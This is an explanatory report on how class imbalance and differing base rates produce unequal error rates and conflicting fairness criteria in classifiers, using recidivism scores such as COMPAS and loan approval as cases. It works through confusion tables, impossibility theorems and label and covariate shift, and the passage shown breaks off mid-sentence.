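# Class imbalance and unequal error rates in deployed classifiers, with recidivism prediction and loan approval as cases

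## Class imbalance, base rates and the ways a classifier can be wrong

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a few categories using recorded facts about it. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default. Courts in parts of the United States use them to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. Developers fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to people whose outcomes are not yet known. All classifiers make mistakes, and the error rate is rarely the same for each outcome or each group of people. The differences can be large, and much of them comes from how common each outcome is, both overall and within each group.

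### From features to a decision

The recorded facts about a person, such as age, prior arrests or late payments, are *features*. The outcome to predict, such as whether the person repays a loan or is rearrested, is the *class*. In training, an algorithm searches past cases for patterns that link features to classes and produces a function that turns any set of features into a *score*. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, describe the ideal score as a kind of lookup table. If the police rearrest 30 of every 100 people with a given record, the ideal score for that record is 0.30. No dataset is big enough to fill in the table for every combination of features, so real scores are approximations.

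A score becomes a decision once someone picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a person as a risk. Lowering the threshold flags more of the people who will default or reoffend, but also more of those who will not.

In what follows, the positive class is always the feared event (rearrest or default), so a false positive is a person wrongly treated as a risk. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) follows this convention because the feared event is the reason for making the assessment, and teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University do the same for both rearrest and default. Work on lending often reverses the labels. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats qualifying for a loan as the positive prediction, so its false positive, a loan to someone who defaults, is a false negative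 here. Its "equal opportunity" criterion, under which the same share of non-defaulters in each group qualifies for credit, becomes a requirement of equal false positive rates under the convention used here.

### The four-cell table

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 50 of them reoffend. The *base rate*, the share of the population in the positive class, is 5%. A rule that flags nobody is right about the 950 who don't reoffend, so it is 95% accurate even though it misses all 50 who do.

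Now take a rule that does some work. It flags 130 people, of whom 35 go on to reoffend.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffends (positive) | 35 true positives | 15 false negatives | 50 |
| Does not reoffend (negative) | 95 false positives | 855 true negatives | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

All the usual error measures are ratios of numbers in this table:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct: (35 + 855) / 1,000 = 89%.
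- The *true positive rate* is the share of actual positives that the rule flags: 35 / 50 = 70%. The *false negative rate* is the remainder, 15 / 50 = 30%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the rule wrongly flags: 95 / 950 = 10%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are actual positives: 35 / 130 = 27%.

The working rule is less accurate than the rule that flags nobody. When one class is rare, accuracy mostly reflects performance on the common class. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes this problem. One remedy in the survey is *balanced accuracy*, which gives both classes equal weight. It usually averages the share of correct decisions among positives with the share among negatives. The rule that flags nobody then gets 50%, no better than a coin toss, and the working rule gets 80%.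 Another common summary, the *area under the curve* or AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a flag is wrong, because both count the same 95 wrongly flagged people. The first divides them by everyone who would not have reoffended, and the second by everyone flagged. Only 10% of the people who would not have reoffended are flagged, but 73% of the flags are mistakes, because these people outnumber those who would have reoffended by 19 to 1. Berk and colleagues distinguish the two by calling errors among flagged or unflagged people "use" errors, since a judge deciding a case sees the prediction and does not yet know the outcome. A person who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the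 false positive rate.

The table is harder to fill in with real data. Researchers seldom observe reoffending itself, so they rely on arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. "Default" also needs a definition, which in the US Federal Reserve data discussed in *Classification* includes falling 90 days behind on an account. The decision can also keep the outcome from being observed. A jailed defendant has little chance to be rearrested, and an applicant denied a loan cannot default on it, so nobody learns whether those predictions were right.

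### Three different things called imbalance

*Class imbalance* means that one outcome is much rarer than the other, as in the invented 1,000-person example. It can occur even in a population that isn't divided into groups. Real cases are similar. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020) studied offenders at arraignment, the hearing where a court reads the charges. In their test data, 7.5% of White offenders and 11.3% of Black offenders were later arrested for a violent crime. A classifier that flagged nobody would have been about 92% accurate for White offenders and 89% accurate for Black offenders.

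*Group-size imbalance* means that one group supplies far fewer training cases than another. Of the 174,047 people in the Federal Reserve credit data with both a score and an outcome, 133,165 were White and 7,906 were Asian. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) defines class imbalance and group imbalance separately. The imbalance ratio is the proportion of positives in the dataset, and the group ratio is the proportion of people in the protected group. A dataset can have one imbalance without the other, but having both is worse than having either alone. If a group makes up 100 of the 1,000 people above and has the same 5% base rate, it contains only five reoffenders. That is too few to measure the group's false negative rate reliably, because one more miss among them changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

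Base rates can also differ between groups, which Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call prevalence imbalance in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. This can happen even when no class is rare. In the Florida records behind the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score, the two outcomes were close to evenly split across both groups combined. But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports a recidivism rate of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants.

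Two hypothetical parole tables from Berk and colleagues show how a difference in base rates can make a classifier's predictions more reliable for one group than another, even when its error rates are equal. In the table for women, 500 of 1,000 fail on parole, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 40%. The table for men doubles the number who fail to 1,000 but keeps the number who succeed at 500 and both error rates at 40%. A prediction of failure is then correct 60% of the time for women and 75% of the time for men, while a prediction of success is wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% of the time for men.

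Holding the meaning of the score fixed across groups instead makes their error rates diverge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and gives everyone a score that matches their actual probability. At every threshold common to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Removing race or sex from the inputs does not fix this, because the disparity can arise purely from who the model is applied to, even when its predictions do not depend on group membership (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). A related problem, *label shift*, occurs when base rates change between training and use while the mix of people within each class stays the same.

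"Class" has a different meaning in American law, where a "protected class" is a group of people whom statutes shield from discrimination based on a trait such as race, sex or religion. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act among these statutes. This report calls a protected class a "group", and "class imbalance" does not refer to how many of its members are in the data.

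### Criteria of fairness

Most statistical definitions of fairness require some quantity to be the same in every group. In the notation used here, Y = 1 if the feared event happens and Ŷ = 1 if the classifier flags the person. S is the score, G is the group, and a and b are any two groups.

- *Calibration within groups*: among members of any group with a risk score of s, a share s turn out positive. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s.
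- *Predictive parity*: a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).
- *Equalized odds*: true and false positive rates are the same in every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.
- *Demographic parity*: the classifier flags the same share of every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in the field. Equalized odds is also called separation, error rate balance or classification parity, and demographic parity is also called statistical parity or independence.

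The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.6 stands for a higher risk in one group than in another, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. Predictive parity requires a flag to be right equally often in each group, which calibrated scores don't guarantee. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the flagged members of one group mostly have scores near 0.9 while those of another mostly have scores near 0.6. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, a flag will be right about 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

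Equalized odds compares people who have the same actual outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces its appeal to horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike, so two people who would both have repaid a loan should face the same risk of refusal. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version for scores, which requires groups to have the same average score among actual positives and the same average score among actual negatives. They proved that a score can satisfy both this version and calibration only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal.

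Demographic parity does not take the outcome into account. It can be appealing in hiring or admissions, where an institution may want or need to accept people from different groups at equal rates. Chouldechova finds it hard to motivate for recidivism and leaves it out of her analysis. The criterion also doesn't measure how well decisions are made within each group. A firm could satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it selected the same proportion of each.

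### Who pays for a mistake

A false positive can mean jail before trial, higher bail or a longer sentence for a defendant who would not have reoffended, and taxpayers pay for the jail time. A false negative does the defendant little harm and mostly hurts the victim of the next offence. The consequences of an error also depend on what the prediction is used for. Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide who gets help in reducing their risk, so a person it wrongly flags as high risk may receive something closer to a benefit.

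In lending, a false positive is a creditworthy applicant who pays more or gets no loan. If the lender refuses the loan, it also loses the interest. A false negative costs the lender whatever part of the loan it cannot recover, and it leaves the borrower with a default on record. The lender's accounts include the lost interest and principal, but not the effect of a refusal on the applicant.

The threshold should depend on the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake. With a calibrated score, flagging a person is worthwhile when the score times the weight of a false negative exceeds (one minus the score) times the weight of a false positive. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 50%. Berk and Kuchibhotla weighted false negatives eight times as heavily as false positives, which implies a threshold of one in nine, or about 11%. *Classification* supposes, for illustration, that a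 bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in seven.

Nobody has settled how heavily to weigh false negatives against false positives in criminal justice. Chouldechova cites estimates that give a false negative anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times the weight of a false positive. By contrast, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives a false prediction that someone will miss a court date twice the weight of a failure to predict it, in line with what officials seemed to prefer. Berk and Kuchibhotla regard the ratio as a policy choice, and they note that if a developer doesn't choose one, the algorithm still has one built in. Standard software usually weights both errors equally, which can produce a rule that flags almost nobody when one class is rare.

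Mathematics, controlled experiments and audits all provide evidence about how unequal errors arise and what can be done about them. Mathematical proofs show what must follow from given base rates, whatever the software. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately change the balance of a dataset, retrain the classifier and count the errors. Audits of tools in use lack that control, but they cover real defendants and borrowers. The measurements are only a starting point for legal and ethical arguments about whether a disparity is unlawful or wrong.

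## What theory says about imbalance within one population

### Why a rare class needs stronger evidence

When positives are rare, a classifier built only to minimize mistakes can miss most of them, even with unlimited data and no design flaw. This is because, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a person is positive depends on how common positives are as well as on the person's features.

Let p be the base rate. Write f₁(x) for how common the features x are among positives, and f₀(x) for how common they are among negatives. Bayes' rule gives the risk of a person with features x:

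P(Y = 1 | x) = p f₁(x) / [p f₁(x) + (1 − p) f₀(x)]

Dividing this by the same expression for the negative class cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

log [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] = log [p / (1 − p)] + log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The left side is the log-odds that this person is a positive. The first term on the right is the log-odds before anyone looks at the features, and it depends only on the base rate. The second term, the log-likelihood ratio, measures the evidence by how many times more common these features are among positives than among negatives.

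A rule that minimises the total number of mistakes flags a person when their risk is above 50%. At a base rate of 50%, it flags anyone whose features are even slightly more common among positives than among negatives. At a base rate of 20%, the features must be more than four times as common among positives, and at 5%, more than nineteen times.

Suppose a score follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. The log-likelihood ratio at score s is 1.5s − 1.125, so the threshold that maximises accuracy is

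t = 0.75 + ln[(1 − p) / p] / 1.5.

| Base rate | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% | 50% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 43% | 4.7% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% | 64% | 95.2% | 95% |

The score separates the classes equally well in every row, with an AUC of 0.86. Only the base rate and the threshold change. Accuracy rises from 77% to 95% while the share of positives caught falls from 77% to 11%. In the last row, the rule flags about nine people in every 1,000, six of them correctly. Its accuracy is about a quarter of a percentage point higher than if it flagged nobody.

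More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true distributions, but changing the weights would. If a false negative counts w times as much as a false positive, the threshold falls by ln(w)/1.5. With the eight-to-one ratio from the arraignment study described earlier, the threshold at a 5% base rate drops to 1.33. The rule then catches 57% of positives, its false positive rate rises to 9%, and its accuracy falls to 89%. Better features would also help. If they raised the positives' mean score from 1.5 to 3, the accuracy-maximising rule at a 5% base rate would catch 70% of positives. A low true positive rate on a rare class therefore doesn't prove that a score is poor, because the developer may have left the two errors equally weighted.

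### One rule for two groups

The same reasoning applies when a developer fits one rule to a population of two groups. Ma and colleagues analyse a rule that uses features but not group membership. They divide the training data into four cells, the positives and negatives of groups A and B, and work out how the cell sizes affect each group's true positive rate. Their main theorems concern the most accurate rule for a given mix of cells, so the gaps in true positive rate they describe would remain with unlimited data.

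In these theorems, the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower true positive rate, which makes sense only when the positive class is something people want. But the mathematics still holds if the two classes are swapped, so the theorems also describe when one group's non-reoffenders or creditworthy borrowers face more false positives.

The first mechanism is a difference in base rates. Suppose A has the higher base rate. Ma and colleagues compare the real population with a hypothetical one in which extra positives from B, with the same features as B's real positives, raise B's base rate to A's. At any features x, the additions multiply the odds of being positive by

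1 + (OR − 1) × ω_B(x).

Here OR is A's base-rate odds divided by B's, and ω_B(x) is B's share of the positives who have features x. With base rates of 50% for A and 40% for B, OR is 1.5. The odds rise by half for features found only among B's positives, stay the same for features found only among A's positives, and never fall. The rule for the hypothetical population therefore flags everyone the original rule flags, plus some people whose original risk was between 40% and 50%.

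The effect on the gap depends on who is in that band just below the boundary. The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the difference in base rates produces a gap in true positive rates of at least

C × ln[1 + 4(1 − α)(p_A − p_B)],

where α is A's share of the population and C is a positive constant. The main condition is that B is overrepresented among the positives in the band: its share there must exceed its share of all positives by some fixed margin. The band must also contain more than a negligible share of all positives, and A's true positive rate must be at least as high as B's even after balancing. C is larger when B's overrepresentation is stronger and when more positives lie close to the boundary.

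B's positives are plausibly overrepresented among the people who lose their flags under the original rule when those positives have unusual features. The training data then contain few positives with those features, so their estimated risk can end up just below 50%. But B's positives may not be overrepresented, and the original rule can then narrow the gap between the groups. Suppose the balanced rule would catch 80% of A's positives and 75% of B's. If 4% of A's positives and 10% of B's lose their flags under the original rule, it catches 76% and 65%, and the difference in base rates has widened the gap from 5 points to 11. If instead 10% of A's positives and 4% of B's lose their flags, the original rule catches 70% and 71%. The difference in base rates has then nearly closed the gap, and balancing the data would reopen it.

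The second mechanism is unequal group size. Suppose people with a certain record have a 40% risk in group A and a 65% risk in group B, and the record is equally common in both groups. If A makes up 90% of the population, the pooled risk for that record is 42.5% and the rule flags nobody who has it. If the developer instead combines the groups in equal proportions, the risk within each group stays the same, but the pooled risk rises to 52.5% and the rule flags everyone who has the record.

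The second theorem generalises this example. Suppose that, in a band just below the boundary, B's members are more likely to be positive than A's members with the same features. If the first theorem's conditions on the band and on the balanced rule also hold, the gap is at least a constant times (α − ½), the amount by which A's share of the population exceeds half. If the same features imply the same risk in both groups, group size makes no difference to the most accurate rule. A lower base rate in B tends to lower B's risk at any given features, which makes the theorem's condition less likely to hold, so the effects of the two mechanisms do not simply add up. A small group also gives the developer fewer cases to learn from. Ma and colleagues account for this separately, with an error term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

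Making all four cells the same size doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates, because the positives in A and B may still have different features. If data collection undersampled a group, rebalancing can bring the data closer to the real population. But if the groups really do have different base rates, rebalancing fits the rule to base rates that differ from the real ones, which may make it less accurate for the real population.

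### An identity that ties error rates to base rates

Chouldechova derived a constraint that needs no assumptions about features, because it follows from the four-cell table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The rule flags TPR × pN positives and FPR × (1 − p)N negatives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among flagged people, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two versions of that ratio equal and rearranging gives

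FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the positive predictive value is 60% and the true positive rate is 65% in both groups, each group has 1,000 people, and the base rates are 50% and 40%. In the first group, the classifier flags 325 of the 500 positives and 217 of the 500 negatives, for a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, it flags 260 of the 400 positives and 173 of the 600 negatives, for a false positive rate of 29%.

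A developer can choose which quantity differs between the groups. To keep the false positive rate at 43% and the positive predictive value at 60% in both groups, the classifier would have to identify 97.5% of the second group's positives, compared with 65% of the first group's. Keeping both error rates equal would lower the second group's positive predictive value to 50%.

When a classifier satisfies predictive parity, meaning its positive predictive value is the same for two groups, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base-rate odds times the ratio of their true positive rates. Chouldechova applied this identity to COMPAS, which roughly satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. In her data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders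 in each group, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.63 times that for White defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which brought the ratio closer to the near-doubling that ProPublica reported.

She also calculated how such a gap affects sentences under a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum penalty and those rated low-risk the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the false positive rates are 43% and 29% and the maximum is two years longer than the minimum, the averages differ by about 3.4 months.

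### Calibrated scores and people far from the threshold

The Chouldechova identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, which a small invented example can illustrate. Two groups have 900 members each, and everyone has a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 80% of people who score 0.8 are positives, as are 20% of people who score 0.2. The rule flags anyone who scores above 0.5.

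| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 (positives among them) | 450 (360) | 300 (240) |
| People with score 0.2 (positives among them) | 450 (90) | 600 (120) |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% |
| Average score among positives | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Average score among negatives | 0.32 | 0.27 |

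Of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, this score meets calibration and fails both requirements on average scores. A short argument, close to one by Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, shows why no adjustment can satisfy all three. Suppose positives have an average score of u in both groups, and negatives an average of v. A group's overall average score is then pu + (1 − p)v, and calibration makes that average equal to p. Writing this equation for each group and subtracting one from the other gives

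(p_A − p_B)(u − v) = p_A − p_B.

If the base rates differ, u − v must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every positive must then have a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both sides of the equation are zero for any u and v. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are therefore the theorem's only two exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

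The rule in the table treats people with the same risk identically, but the groups' error rates differ. Half of A's members have an 80% risk, compared with a third of B's, so a larger share of A's negatives are above the threshold. Economists and statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. We can see what standard a decision-maker applies from how they treat people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group.

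The same rule can produce different error rates even when two groups have equal base rates. Suppose everyone in a group C has a risk of 40%. C has the same base rate as B, but the rule flags none of its members, so its true and false positive rates are both zero. Error rates alone, whether equal or unequal, cannot show whether a court or lender held one group to a stricter standard.

The spread of predicted risk depends on the data as well as on the people, so a gap in error rates explained by infra-marginality may still be partly due to poor data. If a lender's records contain nothing that separates good borrowers from bad ones within a group, a calibrated model gives every member the group's average risk, and the group looks like C. Better records might spread the scores out, and the error rates would change without any change in the borrowers. An auditor would need to know how informative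 the features are for each group before attributing a gap to the distribution of risk.

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed that, in pretrial release decisions, a single risk threshold for all defendants best serves public safety for a given cost of detention. They also showed that several common fairness criteria generally require a different threshold for each race. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they found that the trade-off between public safety and these criteria can be large in practice.

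### How much unfairness there is to distribute

The impossibility theorems rule out meeting every criterion exactly, but not by how much a score must miss them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an equation for the size of the violations. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups:

imbalance among positives + imbalance among negatives + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

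The first two terms are the differences between the groups' average scores within each class. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual outcome rates at the same score. Each term's weight is larger where there are more people and both groups are well represented. On the right, MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and the bracket is A's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives. The paper's name for the right-hand side is the "total unfairness budget".

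In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group A contains 55.6% of the positives and 45.5% of the negatives, a difference of 0.101, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.101, or about 0.016. Because the score is calibrated in both groups, imbalance accounts for the whole budget, with 0.009 among positives and 0.007 among negatives. A more accurate calibrated score, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same base rates, would have a mean squared error of 0.09 and a budget of about 0.009.

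Kleinberg and colleagues' result follows directly from the identity. If all three terms on the left are zero, the right side must be zero too, which requires either perfect prediction or equal base rates. When prediction is imperfect, a correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to another, and a correction that increases the error also increases the total. The paper's experiments on the COMPAS data fit this pattern. Adding features made the models more accurate and reduced the total, while standard fairness algorithms reduced one kind of violation, increased another and raised the total.

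The paper's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements holds only for the net total, because positive and negative terms can cancel. A score could strongly favour group A among positives and group B among negatives and still have a small net total, so a regulator who cares about the worst single gap learns little from it.

The impossibility also depends on the outcome having only two values. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only feature shows whether it is above or below one half. The score is 0.75 for people in the upper half and 0.25 for those in the lower half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The score is then calibrated within both groups and balanced at every outcome level, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average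 outcomes differ.

### The cost of equal error rates

In the two-group example, a developer can equalize both error rates only by treating some people with the same risk differently. The most accurate rule that achieves equalized odds using these scores leaves a random 14% of A's high-scoring members unflagged and flags a random 7% of B's low-scoring members. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 17%, but the overall error rate rises from 20% to 23.4%.

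The height of such a floor depends on how well the score works in each group. Under equalized odds, both groups must have the same pair of error rates, and that pair must be achievable in the group that is harder to predict. Smola and Smola computed the most informative rule with equal error rates on three datasets, including COMPAS, using ten random splits of each. They measured information as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict scored as high on this measure as any threshold would have allowed, so equalizing the error rates lowered the measure only in the other group.

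They also proved a general bound on errors. Let ε be the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Smola and Smola show that, in each group, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is at most (ε + ρ)/|p_A − p_B|. Rearranged, this becomes a lower bound on error:

false negative rate + false positive rate ≥ 1 − (ε + ρ)/|p_A − p_B|

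Under equalized odds, ρ is zero. If two groups' base rates are 50% and 40% and a regulator allows their flagged shares to differ by at most 5 points, the false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 50%. If the regulator also requires demographic parity, ε is zero and the error rates must add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* reaches the same conclusion about these two criteria and gives an example of an invented bank that meets both. The bank screens mortgage applicants from a younger group, in which 10% would repay on time, and an older group, in which 33% would. In each group, it shortlists 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across groups, but the shortlist provides no information about who will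 repay.

Two groups with equal error rates can still differ in accuracy. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) derives that, under equalized odds, their accuracies differ by |p_A − p_B| × |TPR + FPR − 1|, where p_A and p_B are the groups' base rates. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 70%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% and base rates of 50% and 40%, accuracy is 80% in the first group and 82% in the second. The paper correctly states that the difference disappears if TPR + FPR = 1, but wrongly describes such a model as no better than random. A random rule has equal true and false positive rates, whereas a sum of 1 means that the rule is equally accurate on both classes, as in the first row of the normal-score table.

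### Applying the proofs to a real tool

Chouldechova's identity holds for every set of yes-or-no decisions, including those made by a judge or loan officer without software. If base rates differ between groups, no imperfect but useful classifier can have both equal positive predictive values and equal error rates across them. An auditor can also use the identity to check published figures, because any three of the base rate, positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate determine the fourth.

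But the proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Suppose 50% of each group reoffends, and the police arrest every reoffender in one group but only 80% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, as in the examples above, and every theorem applies to the arrest records. The criteria conflict only because the police arrest reoffenders in the two groups at different rates, which no one could detect from the arrest data alone.

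Applying the theorems of Ma and colleagues takes more information, since they depend on where each group's positives lie. An auditor could check the main condition by comparing B's share of the positives who scored just below the threshold with its share of all positives. That requires outcomes for people on both sides of the threshold, and a lender doesn't have outcomes for applicants it refused. Even when the conditions hold, the theorems give only a minimum for the gap, and the actual gap can be much larger.

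Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' features have different distributions, a classifier that passes any finite list of fairness tests comparing group averages will still fail another test of that kind. The result covers a very broad class of tests, including tests for differences that nobody would consider unfair. They acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose criteria for a particular use, and does not show that every classifier is unfair in a sense that matters.

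The formulas also treat the base rate as fixed, but people may respond to the rule. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) studies cases in which the data depend on the algorithm. Offending raises a person's chance of being flagged from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. If that gap is smaller in one group, its members have less to gain from not offending. Equal error rates remove this difference in incentives, which Patty and Penn consider an advantage. A rule that changes incentives can also change the base rate that the developer used to set the threshold.

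## What happens when a classifier moves to a population with different base rates

Courts and banks usually apply a classifier to people who differ from those in its training data. The new group may live somewhere else, or the economy may have changed since the data was collected. Base rates tend to differ as well. Whether the error rates measured in testing still hold depends on what else changed with the base rate.

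### Three ways a base rate can change

Under *label shift*, the base rate P(Y) changes but the distribution of features within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, defaulters make up a larger or smaller share of the new population, but their features are distributed as they were in the old one. In the group-wise form, P(X | Y, G) stays the same for each group G while P(Y | G) changes, possibly by a different amount in each group.

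Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of features, P(X), changes but the risk given the features, P(Y | X), does not. The base rate changes only because the proportion of people with high-risk features changes.

The risk can also change while the features stay the same, as when an economic recovery makes every kind of borrower less likely to default. Researchers call any change in P(Y | X) *concept shift*. Strictly, label shift also involves concept shift, because under Bayes' rule the risk at given features depends on the base rate.

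In the previous section's example, half of group A's members have a calibrated score of 0.8, half have 0.2, and the rule flags everyone with 0.8. The group's base rate could fall from 50% to 40% in any of these three ways. In the last column, an economic recovery cuts everyone's odds of default by the same factor.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Label shift | Same people, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
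| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people with score 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Actual risk at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| Actual risk at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 67% | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% | 20% | 27% |

Covariate shift changes a classifier's error rates but keeps its scores accurate, while label shift makes the scores inaccurate but leaves the error rates unchanged. If the mix of people stays the same but the risk for people with given characteristics changes, the scores become inaccurate and the error rates change too. The true positive rate therefore stays the same under label shift, while it rises in one of the other two cases and falls in the other.

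### Which kind fits default and rearrest

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the features cause the outcome. Label shift is more natural when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same.

Late payments and prior arrests come before the default or rearrest that a classifier predicts, which makes covariate shift more plausible. If a lender starts advertising to younger borrowers, its mix of applicants changes, but the risk for a borrower with a given record may stay the same. A recession or a new policing policy is closer to the last column of the table, because people with the same records become more likely to default or be arrested. The risk for a given record can also change when a court applies a risk tool to a later birth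 cohort.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) lists credit risk and recidivism among the settings where group-wise label shift may hold. For credit risk, this is defensible if a lasting trait, such as financial fragility, causes both late payments and default, because an increase in fragile borrowers would then produce something close to label shift. It is less defensible if most defaults follow a job loss that nothing in the borrower's record predicted.

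*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), concept shift, a change in risk given the features, is common in tabular data, often because the dataset lacks relevant variables. For example, if a lender doesn't record job security, applicants with the same recorded features will default more often when layoffs rise. Concept shift also seems harder for models to handle. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two methods for tabular data on nine datasets, and both were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift.

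### What carries over and what drifts

If group-wise label shift holds, the distribution of features within each class and group stays the same. A fixed rule that uses only features and group membership therefore flags exactly the same share of each class within each group as before. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds before the shift also satisfies it afterwards. Each group's AUC and its average score within each class also stay the same.

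Demographic parity has no such protection, because the share of a group that the rule flags depends on its base rate p:

flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The gap between groups A and B is therefore

p_A(TPR_A − FPR_A) − p_B(TPR_B − FPR_B) + (FPR_A − FPR_B).

By Chouldechova's identity, positive predictive value also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both group A and group B, and each group has a base rate of 40%. It flags 34% of each group, and 82% of the flags are correct. If B's base rate rises to 50% and the error rates stay the same, the classifier flags 40% of B, and 88% of those flags are correct. It still satisfies equalized odds, because the error rates are equal across groups, but it no longer satisfies demographic parity (equal flag rates) or predictive parity (equal shares of correct flags).

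Demographic parity can survive a shift if the changes in the two groups offset each other. From the flagged-share formula, Asiaee and Aryan derive a condition that amounts to

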